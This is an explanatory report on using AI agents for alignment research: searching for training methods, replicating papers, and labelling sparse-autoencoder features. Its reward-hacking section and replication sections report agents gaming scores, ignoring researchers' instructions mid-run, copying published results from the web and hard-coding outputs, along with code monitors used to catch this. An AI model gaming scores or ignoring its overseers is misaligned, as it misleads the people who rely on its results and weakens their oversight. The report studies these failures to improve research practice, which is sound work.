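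### Why the human comparison is not like for like

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven failures, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, not counting the GPU, while a researcher cost $150 an hour.

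The researchers wrote a proposal, the study team implemented it with three random seeds, and the researchers never saw a score or revised their idea. The agents' result, by contrast, is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. In the human proposal for deception that Chen and colleagues publish, the writer describes the settings as starting values to tune, but had no chance to tune them against the benchmarks. The geometric mean and the gate make it hard for a first attempt to score well, since an idea scores zero if it fails on one benchmark or one capability test. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the gate and scored above zero.

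The largest published difference between agents and humans also compares averages. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaging their best results over several runs, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

A fairer experiment would give the researchers 150 scored attempts too, or compare their ideas with the agents' first proposals. Chen and colleagues don't claim a direct comparison. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. The evidence supports this division of labour reasonably well, but it shows only that many scored attempts beat one unscored attempt, not that agents have better ideas than experienced researchers.

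### Claude Sonnet 5 trains an early Claude Opus 4.8

In the main experiments, the agents ran on a much stronger model than the ones they trained. Developers would eventually want the reverse, with a current model helping to align its successor. Chen and colleagues tried this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to train. The checkpoint had already received some supervised training on alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training.

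Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. Its solutions were again scored with the audit across ten failures. They also had to pass checks that the trained model did not refuse too much, get significantly worse on any failure, or recognise more often that it was being tested. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, with the full production training, closed 72%.

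The result is impressive for so little data, but 65% is the highest of more than 50 scores on the same audit that guided the search. Production training also has to cover far more than these ten failures, so Anthropic's claim that the solution was about 15,000 times more efficient is hard to interpret. The study also didn't test whether the improvement survives later reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo it.

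### How much direction helps

In April, Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine agents without giving them starting directions. The agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as training the student on its own predictions. According to Anthropic, they reached almost three times the human baseline, which means a PGR below 0.69. The team whose agents started in different places reached 0.97.

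More detailed direction made the results worse. They were much worse when Claude generated a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents to work through. A fixed workflow, in which every agent had to propose an idea, plan, write code, run a small test and then train in full, also did worse than no workflow. It led agents to start full training runs before they had checked whether an idea's main assumption was true, while agents without a workflow first designed experiments that took little compute. These findings come from development runs that Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale.

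Starting from a human idea did not improve scores in experiments Chen and colleagues ran in August. They compared 30 runs that started from a human-written idea with 30 that chose their own direction on the same failures and models. Agents in the first group had instructions to implement the idea faithfully, then improve it, and to drop it if another approach clearly did better. Both groups reached similar scores. On jailbreaks, the researchers also compared seven teams in which each of the five agents got a different human idea, seven teams that shared one idea, and seven that had none. The teams without human ideas scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the noise.

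One of several possible reasons why direction helped in April but not in August is the literature survey. Every August team had it, and it already contained much of what an experienced researcher would suggest. Chen and colleagues say that their test doesn't show whether human ideas help, since all the agents read published work by people. In a separate test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7% when the survey was removed, although each condition was run only once.

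The problems also differ in whether good methods were already known. The known methods for weak-to-strong supervision had reached a score of only 0.23, so an agent had good reason to try something else. Most of the ten failures have a standard published remedy, which the agents found without help. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. Chen and colleagues found no link between how varied a team's ideas were and how well it scored.

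Sharing results probably also reduces variety. The teams with five different human ideas began with a wider range of methods but lost that advantage within about 20 attempts. Agents in the August study started every attempt in a fresh session and read the leaderboard first, which encourages them to build on whatever is winning. But sharing has benefits too. A team working on sycophancy closed 23.3% of the gap with the forum and 17.1% without it, again in a single run per condition.

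The April result could also be partly luck, because it compares one team of nine with another. When Chen and colleagues repeated conditions in their own study, the differences between repeats were larger than the gaps in these single-run tests. The August comparisons include many more runs.

Still, the difference in problems is the most convincing explanation, and both studies support the conclusion that detailed instructions aren't worth the trouble. The lead can give each agent a vague direction in one sentence, so it is worth doing even if the benefit is uncertain. A human proposal took up to eight hours, or $1,200 at the study's rate, and produced no measurable benefit.

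The restrictions in a brief may affect results more than its suggestions. On sycophancy, agents with a free choice of method closed 26.4% of the gap. When the brief allowed only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, they closed 4.5%, even though they could build any training data they liked. When they could also use a technique that keeps the trained model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy, they closed 18.7%. These results come from one run per condition on one model, but the differences are large.

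A lead may accept a fixed workflow because it is easier to follow. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent system that starts from a single example of bad behaviour. One agent varies the example to find similar requests that also produce the behaviour, and generates harmful and harmless versions of each. A second agent trains the model on a mixture of this data and ordinary training data, adjusts the settings and the mixture based on the results, and repeats this 30 times. The aim was a failure rate below 5% with a loss of at most one point on capability tests.

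On Qwen-2.5-7B, A3 cut sycophancy on an outside benchmark from 68% to 42% and raised a score for political neutrality from 45.7% to 70.4%. The gains were much smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, because the model lost other skills so easily that the agent used 85% of the training budget on ordinary data to protect them. A3 always uses supervised fine-tuning as its main method, so its second stage amounts to a hyperparameter sweep. Nobody has compared A3 with agents free to choose their own workflow on the same failure and model, so we don't know how much the fixed workflow hurts its results.

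### Reward hacking

Searching against a score rewards anything that raises it, including reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what it should measure. Agents did this in both Anthropic studies. In the April study, the researchers put a lot of effort into making the tasks hard to exploit, but none of them predicted the forms the hacking took. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ways around it. The researchers used the chat task for the search because it was the most resistant to hacking, and they detected and disqualified the entries that hacked the score.

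By August, the researchers had added the code monitor and kept the held-out data in an account that the agents couldn't read. After the runs, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the record of every attempt and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. One of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. The true rate may be higher, because the check finds only what the monitor recognises. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the check caught most cases, since cheating still tends to show in the model's reasoning, but it doesn't expect this to hold for all future models. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

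Researchers outside Anthropic have found it hard to tell whether agents gamed the score during a run. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about work at Arcadia Impact, describes runs in which four to six Claude agents make a couple of hundred submissions in about 16 hours. In one run, a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had done valuable work. The team then paused individual agents, asked what they were trying to do, and found that one had spent part of the run gaming the score. Reading every submission would have been impractical, because 200 submissions at five minutes each take nearly 17 hours, longer than the run itself.

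Arcadia's best run came about by accident. The task was to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that later training wouldn't remove it. The first submissions already got the top score, so the agents built harder tests for themselves and arrived at a method that worked. A rerun went much the same way. The worst run was an open-ended writing task with a language model as judge. After about 150 submissions the text had barely changed, and the agents ignored instructions that the researchers gave them during the run. The researchers suspect that their own brief, which fixed the conclusion in advance, may have encouraged this.

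Three runs at one organisation are too few to show how often such things happen, and the tasks were quite different from Anthropic's. But if an experienced lead can misjudge a run with five agents, reading a sample of outputs is weak protection for a much larger run. Most of the protection has to come from held-out tests and isolated data.

### What the lead still does, and for how many agents

Searching for training methods is less routine than a sweep because nobody knows in advance which methods will work, and most fail. The lead seldom has to deal with the failures, though, because a bad method gets a low score and the agent moves on. The cycle of proposing, training and scoring is the same for every method, and the agents ran it hundreds of times without help.

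Separate teams can work on different failures, since a team working on deception needs nothing from a team working on privacy. Work on a single failure divides less well, because the agents seem to gain from reading each other's results but also end up trying the same family of methods. In the week-long run on the larger model, none of the 112 submissions from the last 80 hours improved on the agents' earlier best result.

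These searches are only partly checkable. A program scores each method, but a single benchmark, a loose acceptance check or an unnoticed hack can make a useless method look good, and even a sound method may not transfer to a production model. The searches also leave out fuzzy tasks, where *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human judgment is too unreliable to catch the errors. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them, although they expect both to get harder.

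In both studies, people chose the problem, set the human baseline, designed the score and the gates, and decided how to isolate the test data. In August they also inspected every benchmark by hand. Afterwards they had to decide which results to trust and whether a method was worth trying on a larger model. Almost all of this work comes before the agents start or after they finish.

The fan-out formula gives a rough span. Agents in the August study worked for up to 48 hours, but a lead works only part of that time, so T should be two working days, or 960 minutes. Suppose the lead spends another two days choosing and checking benchmarks, setting the gates and writing the brief for a new failure. Shared by five agents, this comes to 192 minutes each. Reading the team's three best methods for an hour each adds 36 minutes per agent. At 15 minutes each, the 39 confirmed cases of cheating among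 about 50 agents add about 12 more. The total is h = 240 minutes per agent, so N = (960 + 240)/240 = 5, or one team.

If the benchmarks and gates already exist and the brief takes an hour, h falls to 60 minutes and N rises to 17, or about three teams. The team size and the number of cheating cases come from the study, but the working times are guesses. For sweeps, the same formula gave 167. Putting more agents on one failure would raise the calculated N by spreading the lead's preparation over more of them, but they would probably end up trying the same methods. To use more agents well, the lead needs more failures for them to work on, each with its own benchmarks.

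## Replicating published results

An agent that replicates a paper works towards a published result, so its work ought to be easier to check than that of an agent searching for a training method that beats the best score so far. Alignment research needs a lot of replication, because other teams may already be building on a finding that rests on one model and a few hundred prompts. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, which proposes a replication team, says that nobody has yet made a systematic effort to review and verify empirical AI safety papers.

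### Rerunning, rebuilding and testing on new models

People use the word "replication" for three tasks with different standards of success. Suppose a paper reports that a model lies 40% of the time under pressure, and that extra training on honest answers cuts this to 10%.

In a rerun, the agent gets the paper's original code and data and has to make them work. The correct answer is whatever the code produces, apart from random variation. If the code produces 10%, a rerun that gets 10% has succeeded, even if a bug in the code makes that figure meaningless.

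In a rebuild, the agent gets only the paper and writes its own code. If the paper reports 10%, the agent is unlikely to get exactly that, because papers leave out details such as how the training examples were filtered. Somebody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable and whether the agent's code does what the paper describes. A rebuild that gets 14% with the paper's method is better evidence about the published result than one that gets 10% with a different method. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) point out that scientists communicate through papers, not code, and ask whether a paper's description is enough to reproduce its results.

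When a replication uses new models or data, nobody knows the answer beforehand. If the same training cuts lying only to 30% on a newer model, that may be the true result for that model, so the lead can only judge whether the experiment was sound. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), agents replicate 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences and find the new data themselves. The benchmark therefore grades the process as well as the outcome, with 3,128 checkpoints over three stages. Tests on newer models have another problem, because a model may have read the paper during training and recognise the experiment.

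Chance alone can produce a gap between two measurements. If the paper and the rebuild each used 200 prompts and found lying rates of 10% and 16%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1 × 0.9/200 + 0.16 × 0.84/200), or about 3.3 points. The 6-point gap is less than two standard errors, so it is weak evidence that anything is wrong. The published number may also be the best of several results. A faithful rebuild would then usually come out a little worse, because the best of several results is usually partly lucky.

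### Agents now rerun most code unaided

*CORE-Bench* (2024) is the main test of whether agents can rerun a paper's code. It has 270 tasks built from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest of its three levels, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file, and must install the software, run the right scripts and answer questions about the output. In 2024 the best agent solved 60% of the tasks at the easiest level. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores of 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7% for GPT-5 at the hardest level.

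By June 2026 agents had nearly solved the benchmark. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026) ran 20 agents on a corrected version of the hardest level. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks, and several other agents missed only one. Better models explain only part of the rise in scores. GPT-5 had earlier scored 26.7% but reached 84.6% with different scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of the tasks with one scaffold and 94.9% with another.

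Without the corrections, a matching answer is less reliable evidence that an agent reproduced a result. Nadgir and colleagues found errors, such as wrong reference answers, in 15 of the 45 original tasks. They also found 20 tasks that an agent could solve without reproducing anything, for instance by reading a value in an old output file. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to use these shortcuts.

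They also classified 56 failures. In the largest group, 18 failures, the agent computed the wrong quantity, which produces a plausible number and no error message. Agents that repaired the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that gave up on it and wrote their own version. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches. A lead can therefore have agents report every rewrite, and can read those results first.

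*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh et al., 2026) argues that CORE-Bench makes rerunning published code look easier than it is, because the benchmark's papers come from a platform where the code was already known to run. It also notes that in some fields more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even when the data and code are available.

A small experiment by Nadgir and colleagues gives a better idea of the lead's workload. Five researchers reran results from 20 papers, some possibly not reproducible, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. The agent did all the work in 19 of its 25 sessions. In the other six, people stepped in mainly during setup, code runs, comparison of results and investigation of discrepancies. Working without an agent took 2.11 times as long, and five of those sessions reached the three-hour limit. The researchers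 had no verified answers to compare with, so the experiment measures effort but not whether the reruns were right.

### How PaperBench grades a rebuild

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference. One is an alignment paper on how a form of preference optimisation makes a language model less toxic. For each replication, the agent got the paper and clarifications from its authors, but could not look at their code. It had to submit its own code with a script that runs the experiments. The graders then ran the script on a clean machine.

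For every paper, Starace and colleagues wrote a rubric together with one of the authors, which took several weeks each time. A rubric is a tree. At the top is a statement such as "the core contributions have been reproduced", which splits into more and more specific requirements until each one is a yes/no question that an expert could settle in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these end points, or leaves, of three types. Code development leaves ask whether the code implements some part of the method correctly, execution leaves ask whether a particular experiment ran, and result match leaves ask whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper. Each leaf scores 0 or 1, and each requirement above it gets the weighted average of the ones below:

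score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Expert graders needed tens of hours per submission, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, to grade each leaf separately for about $66 per submission. They compared it with human graders on five partial replications. Its F1 score, which accounts for both wrongly passed and wrongly failed leaves, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and guessing gets 0.49. That is accurate enough for averages over hundreds of leaves, but an error on the single leaf that tests the main result would be a serious problem.

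The best agent in the main experiment, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Many agents stopped early, and o1 reached 24.4% when it was prevented from doing so. For the human baseline, eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning attempted four papers, with three attempts per paper. On the three papers with a full comparison, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour. Agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes out of an allowed 12 hours, which suggests that they left out most of the experiments that needed a lot of compute.

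These scores are out of date. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025) reports that GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher on a ten-paper subset than any earlier OpenAI model. Nobody seems to have repeated the human baseline, so it can't show whether current agents replicate papers better than people do.

### How a high mark can hide a failed result

Suppose the rubric for the honesty paper has three leaves with weights 5, 3 and 2. Agent A implements the method and runs every experiment, but the lying rate falls only to 38%. Agent B writes a script that prints "10%".

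| Leaf | Type | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training code follows the paper's method | code development | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both models were trained and tested | execution | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The lying rate falls by at least half | result match | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **80%** | **20%** |

Agent A gets 80% although the paper's only important claim failed. Agent B could pass the last leaf because PaperBench's judge grades that type of leaf without access to the source code. If the leaves had weights of 2, 3 and 5, both agents would score 50%.

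Credit for code can make up much of a real score too. On a version of PaperBench that grades only the code, o1 scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full test under the same setup. The two scores correlated only weakly across attempts.

A lead should therefore get two separate answers: how well the agent followed the method, and whether the main result appeared. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which has agents replicate astrophysics papers, also grades faithfulness to the original methods separately from correctness of the results. PaperBench could combine them because it was designed to measure agents and took the published results as correct. A lead who commissions a replication usually wants to learn about the paper, so if Agent A made no mistakes, its 38% is the most useful thing it could have reported.

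### Rubrics without the authors

Rubrics that take weeks to write can't cover hundreds of papers, so Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) generated theirs automatically in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. Their benchmark, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out. It has 60 minutes and a seventh of a GPU to recreate the figure, at a smaller scale if necessary. Claude Opus 4.7 writes the rubric without seeing the figure, and a coding agent running GPT-5.5 spends ten minutes inspecting the work and may rerun the code.

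The score averages five marks: similarity to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness of the experiment, use of the computing budget, and honesty. An attempt could score zero on the figure and the claim and still get 60%, so the problem in the worked example remains.

Falck and colleagues used these scores to train Faraday, a small model that directs GPT-5.5 as its coding tool. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the machine learning tasks and on 60% of tasks from scientific fields it hadn't trained on. The comparison favours Faraday, because it trained against the same judge that scored it. Human experts also preferred its work, but on attempts that the judge had already scored higher. The qualitative findings may be more useful to a lead. Faraday was more likely than the larger models to implement the mechanism behind a claim, and less likely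 to hard-code outputs or take shortcuts that made its results look better.

Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, found that a prompt alone does not reliably make an agent check whether its evidence supports the paper's claims, so their workflow makes each selected claim a separate target.

### Replications of interpretability papers

Few researchers have had agents replicate whole alignment papers. The closest work is in interpretability, the study of how models work inside. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 on six published analyses of circuits, the sets of components a model uses for particular tasks. They told the agent which components belonged to each circuit, and it had to design its own experiments to find out what each one does.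 GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones.

The agent's results matched the published ones fairly well, but usually not perfectly. The same was true of a simpler system in which the model made no choices and explained a fixed set of experimental results in one pass. The agent's own experiments added so little that agreement with the paper is weak evidence that it discovered anything. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude had memorised at least one of the published analyses, and it could infer others from superficial cues.

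Some of the mismatches were due to problems in the papers. One study had described a component of a small model as always attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the component on 150 new text samples. It attended most to the previous word in only 42% of them. The original label is therefore doubtful, though not clearly wrong, and it took a new experiment to find this out.

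Agents can help with this checking. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reviews interpretability research by running its code. It tests whether the experiments fit together, whether the results reproduce and whether they generalise. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and raised 51 problems that the human reviewers had missed. A lead would still need to work out which of those problems affect the conclusions.

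### Why a mismatch costs more than a match

Checking an agent's number against the published one takes a minute, but an agent that knows the published answer can reach it without doing the experiment. In one CORE-Bench run, an agent with a broken data folder searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experimental condition. It might have passed if it had submitted the right number. An agent can also keep changing its analysis until the result matches. Alizadeh et al. test for this with prompts that prioritize matching the reported results over running the code faithfully.

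Most of these routes can be closed before the work starts. The lead can black out the result, as Falck and colleagues did, and rerun the code on a clean machine. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites and disqualified 10 of 646 runs. A model may still remember a famous result, so it also helps to change something the paper never varied, such as the amount of training data, and see whether the agent's code responds sensibly.

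A mismatch with the published result has at least four possible causes: the paper is wrong, the agent made a mistake, the paper left out a detail that matters, or the difference is noise. Starace and colleagues needed clarifications from every paper's authors, so missing details are common. They also found that the authors' code was often incomplete or had bugs, so checking it doesn't settle the cause either.

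A rough calculation shows that a mismatch leaves the lead unsure whether a paper is right. Suppose that 80% of papers are right, that an agent matches a right result 70% of the time, and that it matches a wrong one 10% of the time. After a match, the probability that the paper is right rises to 0.56/(0.56 + 0.02), or 97%. After a mismatch, it falls to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.18), or 57%. If agents often copy the published result or tune their runs toward it, and so match wrong results half the time, a match raises the probability only from 80% to 85%.

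The agents' own confidence won't help the lead decide which results to investigate. In the tests by Nadgir and colleagues, agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and they were no better than chance at telling their right answers from wrong ones.

More agents can help check a failed replication. If a second agent also fails to reproduce the result, and its errors are independent of the first agent's, the probability that the paper is right falls from 57% to 31%. A 12-hour attempt on PaperBench cost about $400 in model fees in 2025, much less than a day of a researcher's time. But copies of one model are likely to fill a gap in the paper with the same wrong guess, so the extra agents should run on different models. They should also list every choice the paper left open. If two rebuilds disagree, comparing the lists may reveal the missing detail without anyone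 reading all the code.

When an agent tests a published result on a new model, it should first reproduce the result on the original model as a control, then change only the model. Otherwise the lead can't tell a real difference between the models from an error in the replication.

### Ratings and spans

Rerunning a paper's code is fairly routine, since most of the problems are in software that agents can now repair. Rebuilding an experiment from the paper's description is less routine, because each paper leaves out different details. Both are easy to divide among agents, since each paper can be replicated independently. A result that matches the paper can be checked if the lead has made it difficult to copy the published answer, but a mismatch may take longer to understand than the replication took to run.

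The fan-out formula gives very different spans depending on whether a replication succeeds or fails. The times in the table are guesses, though four hours for a failed replication is conservative compared with the tens of hours that experts spent grading whole PaperBench submissions.

| Minutes per paper | Match | Failed replication |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works alone (T) | 480 | 480 |
| Shared brief (60 minutes over 20 papers) | 3 | 3 |
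| Choosing the main claim and the tolerance | 15 | 15 |
| Checking a third of the matches for copying, 30 minutes each | 10 | 0 |
| Finding the cause of the mismatch | 0 | 240 |
| Human time (h) | 28 | 258 |
| Fan-out (N) | 18 | 2.9 |

One lead can't direct many more agents on reruns, because the agents finish sooner. If each agent takes two hours and needs ten minutes of the lead's time, one lead can direct 13 agents.

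The lead doesn't know in advance which papers will fail. If a quarter of the rebuilds fail, the lead spends an average of 85.5 minutes per paper, and N is about 7. The failures take three quarters of the lead's time. Cutting the investigation of a failed rebuild from four hours to one would raise N to about 13, while skipping the copying checks would raise it only to about 7.2.

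## Labelling the internal features of a model at scale

Researchers who map what a model represents internally can't check their results against a published number, as an agent replicating a paper can, because nobody knows beforehand what the map should contain. They want the map because a model's answers may not reveal what produced them. If an internal signal tracked whether a model was deceiving its user, for example, researchers could watch that signal instead of trusting what the model writes.

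Mapping a model's internal activity involves labelling its features, which can number in the millions, and working out how some of them combine to produce one behaviour. Agents need much less direction for the labelling.

### What a sparse autoencoder extracts

When a language model processes a token (a word or a piece of one), each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations, one per neuron. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, and a concept such as Texas corresponds to a combination of many neurons. Researchers call such a combination a feature.

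A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that looks for these combinations. It converts the activations x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b)

x̂ = W_dec·f

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f shows how active one feature is, and training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b to minimise

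L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σfᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so the SAE has to describe each token with only a few features. Some SAEs drop the second term and keep only the largest entries of f, for instance the top 32. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) studied SAEs with as many as 262,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were active on any token.

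Training finds a direction for each feature but doesn't label it. Someone has to do that by reading passages where the feature is active and working out what they have in common. At five minutes per feature, labelling the 131,000 features of one SAE on one layer would take a person working full time more than five years. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a related method to extract 30 million features from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Labelling those at the same rate would take about 1,250 years.

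### How a language model writes and scores a label

Paulo and colleagues ran their SAEs over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. They then showed a language model, which they called the explainer, 40 short passages for each feature with the active tokens marked, and asked for a brief description. One feature was active on phrases such as "will return" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer described it as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 per million labels.

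To score the label, another model sees the label and some passages but not the activations, and has to predict where the feature is active. In the original version, simulation, it predicts a strength sᵢ for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the true activations aᵢ:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6 on the five tokens of "She then refused and declined". The scoring model predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 from the label "the word 'refused'", and these predictions correlate with the actual activations at r = 0.75. With the label "words for turning something down", it predicts 10 for both verbs and 0 elsewhere, and the correlation rises to 0.98.

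Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues added tests that take less. Each measures whether the label helps to separate passages where the feature is active from passages where it is inactive. They also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted the passages, and correlated each method's scores with the ratings.

| Method | What the scoring model does | Score | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
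|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicts the activation of every token | Pearson correlation | 0.60 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | picks out the passages where the feature is active | accuracy | 0.59 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | judges whether the marked tokens are the active ones | accuracy | 0.69 | $676 |
| Surprisal | rates how much the label helps to predict the passage | AUROC | 0.34 | not reported |
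| Embedding | measures how similar the label and the passage are | AUROC | 0.32 | about $50 |

Accuracy is the share of right answers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen active passage ranks above a randomly chosen silent one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The surprisal method ranks passages by log p(passage | label) − log p(passage | dummy label). Fuzzing agrees best with people. At these prices, checking a label costs about thirty times as much as writing it.

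All of these scores look at the text a feature responds to. Some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found one that pushes the model towards words about reputation but had a detection score of only 0.6. For such features they compare text that the model writes normally with text it writes while they alter the feature:

S = E[log p(label | altered text)] − E[log p(label | normal text)]

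S is positive if the label is easier to guess from the altered text. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a label is sometimes bad only because the explainer looked at what activates the feature instead of how the feature affects the model's output.

### From GPT-2's neurons to millions of features

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) began automated labelling at this scale and introduced simulation scoring. It labelled neurons because SAEs were not yet in wide use. GPT-4 wrote and scored a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, and GPT-4's labels were worse than people's. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 labels, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting.

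An audit soon showed that even the high scores were too high. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 itself considered well explained. They treated each label as a prediction of when the neuron would be active, and only 64% of the predicted activations occurred. Changing the neurons' activity also had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept in the label.

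By 2024 the labels were better, partly because SAE features are easier to describe than neurons. Labels that Paulo and colleagues got from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, scored about as well as labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet or from a person. Labels based only on the passages that activated a feature most strongly were precise but missed weaker activations, while labels based on passages from the whole range of activations were sometimes too vague.

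*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applied this pipeline to SAEs trained on several languages and had the same problem. On average, 85% of the activations the labels predicted were real (precision 0.85), but the labels missed about a third of the real ones (recall 0.64). The explainer had seen mostly top examples, often from one or a few languages.

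Some features are active too rarely to be scored properly. In a 131,000-feature SAE, 15% of features were never active in the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues collected, and roughly another 15% were active at most 200 times.

### Why a label can pass a balanced test and be wrong 98% of the time

Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 active and 100 silent passages. Real text isn't balanced like this. Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, and its label catches 90% of them but wrongly predicts activity on 5% of the others:

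| | Balanced test | A million tokens of ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 100 | 1,000 |
| Feature silent | 100 | 999,000 |
| Correctly predicted active | 90 | 900 |
| Wrongly predicted active | 5 | 49,950 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 1.8% |

The general formula, for a feature active on a share π of tokens and a label with recall R and false-positive rate F, is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

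An activation rate of 0.1% is high for a feature. If 60 of 262,000 features are active on each token, the average feature is active on about 0.02% of tokens, and the precision of the same label falls to 0.4%. Precision drops less if the label only has to pick out passages where the feature is active, rather than individual tokens. In passages of 32 tokens, a feature active on 0.1% of tokens could be active in up to 3.2% of passages, which would give a precision of 37%.

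A label with low precision is too broad. Suppose a feature is labelled "deception" but responds only to lies told in court. When the feature is active, the text usually does involve deception, so a lead who spot-checks active passages will find the label convincing. But if the lead uses the feature to monitor a model, it will miss almost every other kind of deception, so its inactivity will be weak evidence that the model is honest.

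A hundred silent passages are too few to catch this. For 50% precision in the example, F would have to be below 0.09%. A label with F = 1% has a 37% chance of producing no errors on 100 silent passages, yet its precision is only 8%. To be 95% confident that F is below 0.09%, the lead needs about 3,300 silent passages with no errors. At the 2024 price of detection scoring, that costs about 20 cents per feature, which is cheap for a few hundred features that matter but adds up to nearly $200,000 for a million. The scoring model would also have to make almost no errors of its own. A cheaper improvement is to pick harder silent passages, such as ones about deception outside court, where a label that is too broad goes wrong.

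### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A label can also be accurate and still reveal nothing about what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of the models with random weights, which have learned nothing.

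They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise for every token, so the same word had a different input each time, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests an explanation. A random network still turns the same word into a similar pattern each time, and an SAE can pick that up. The label "the word 'return'" is then correct, but it describes the text and not anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

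H = −Σpᵢ·log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token i. A feature active on only one token has H = 0. H rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in random models.

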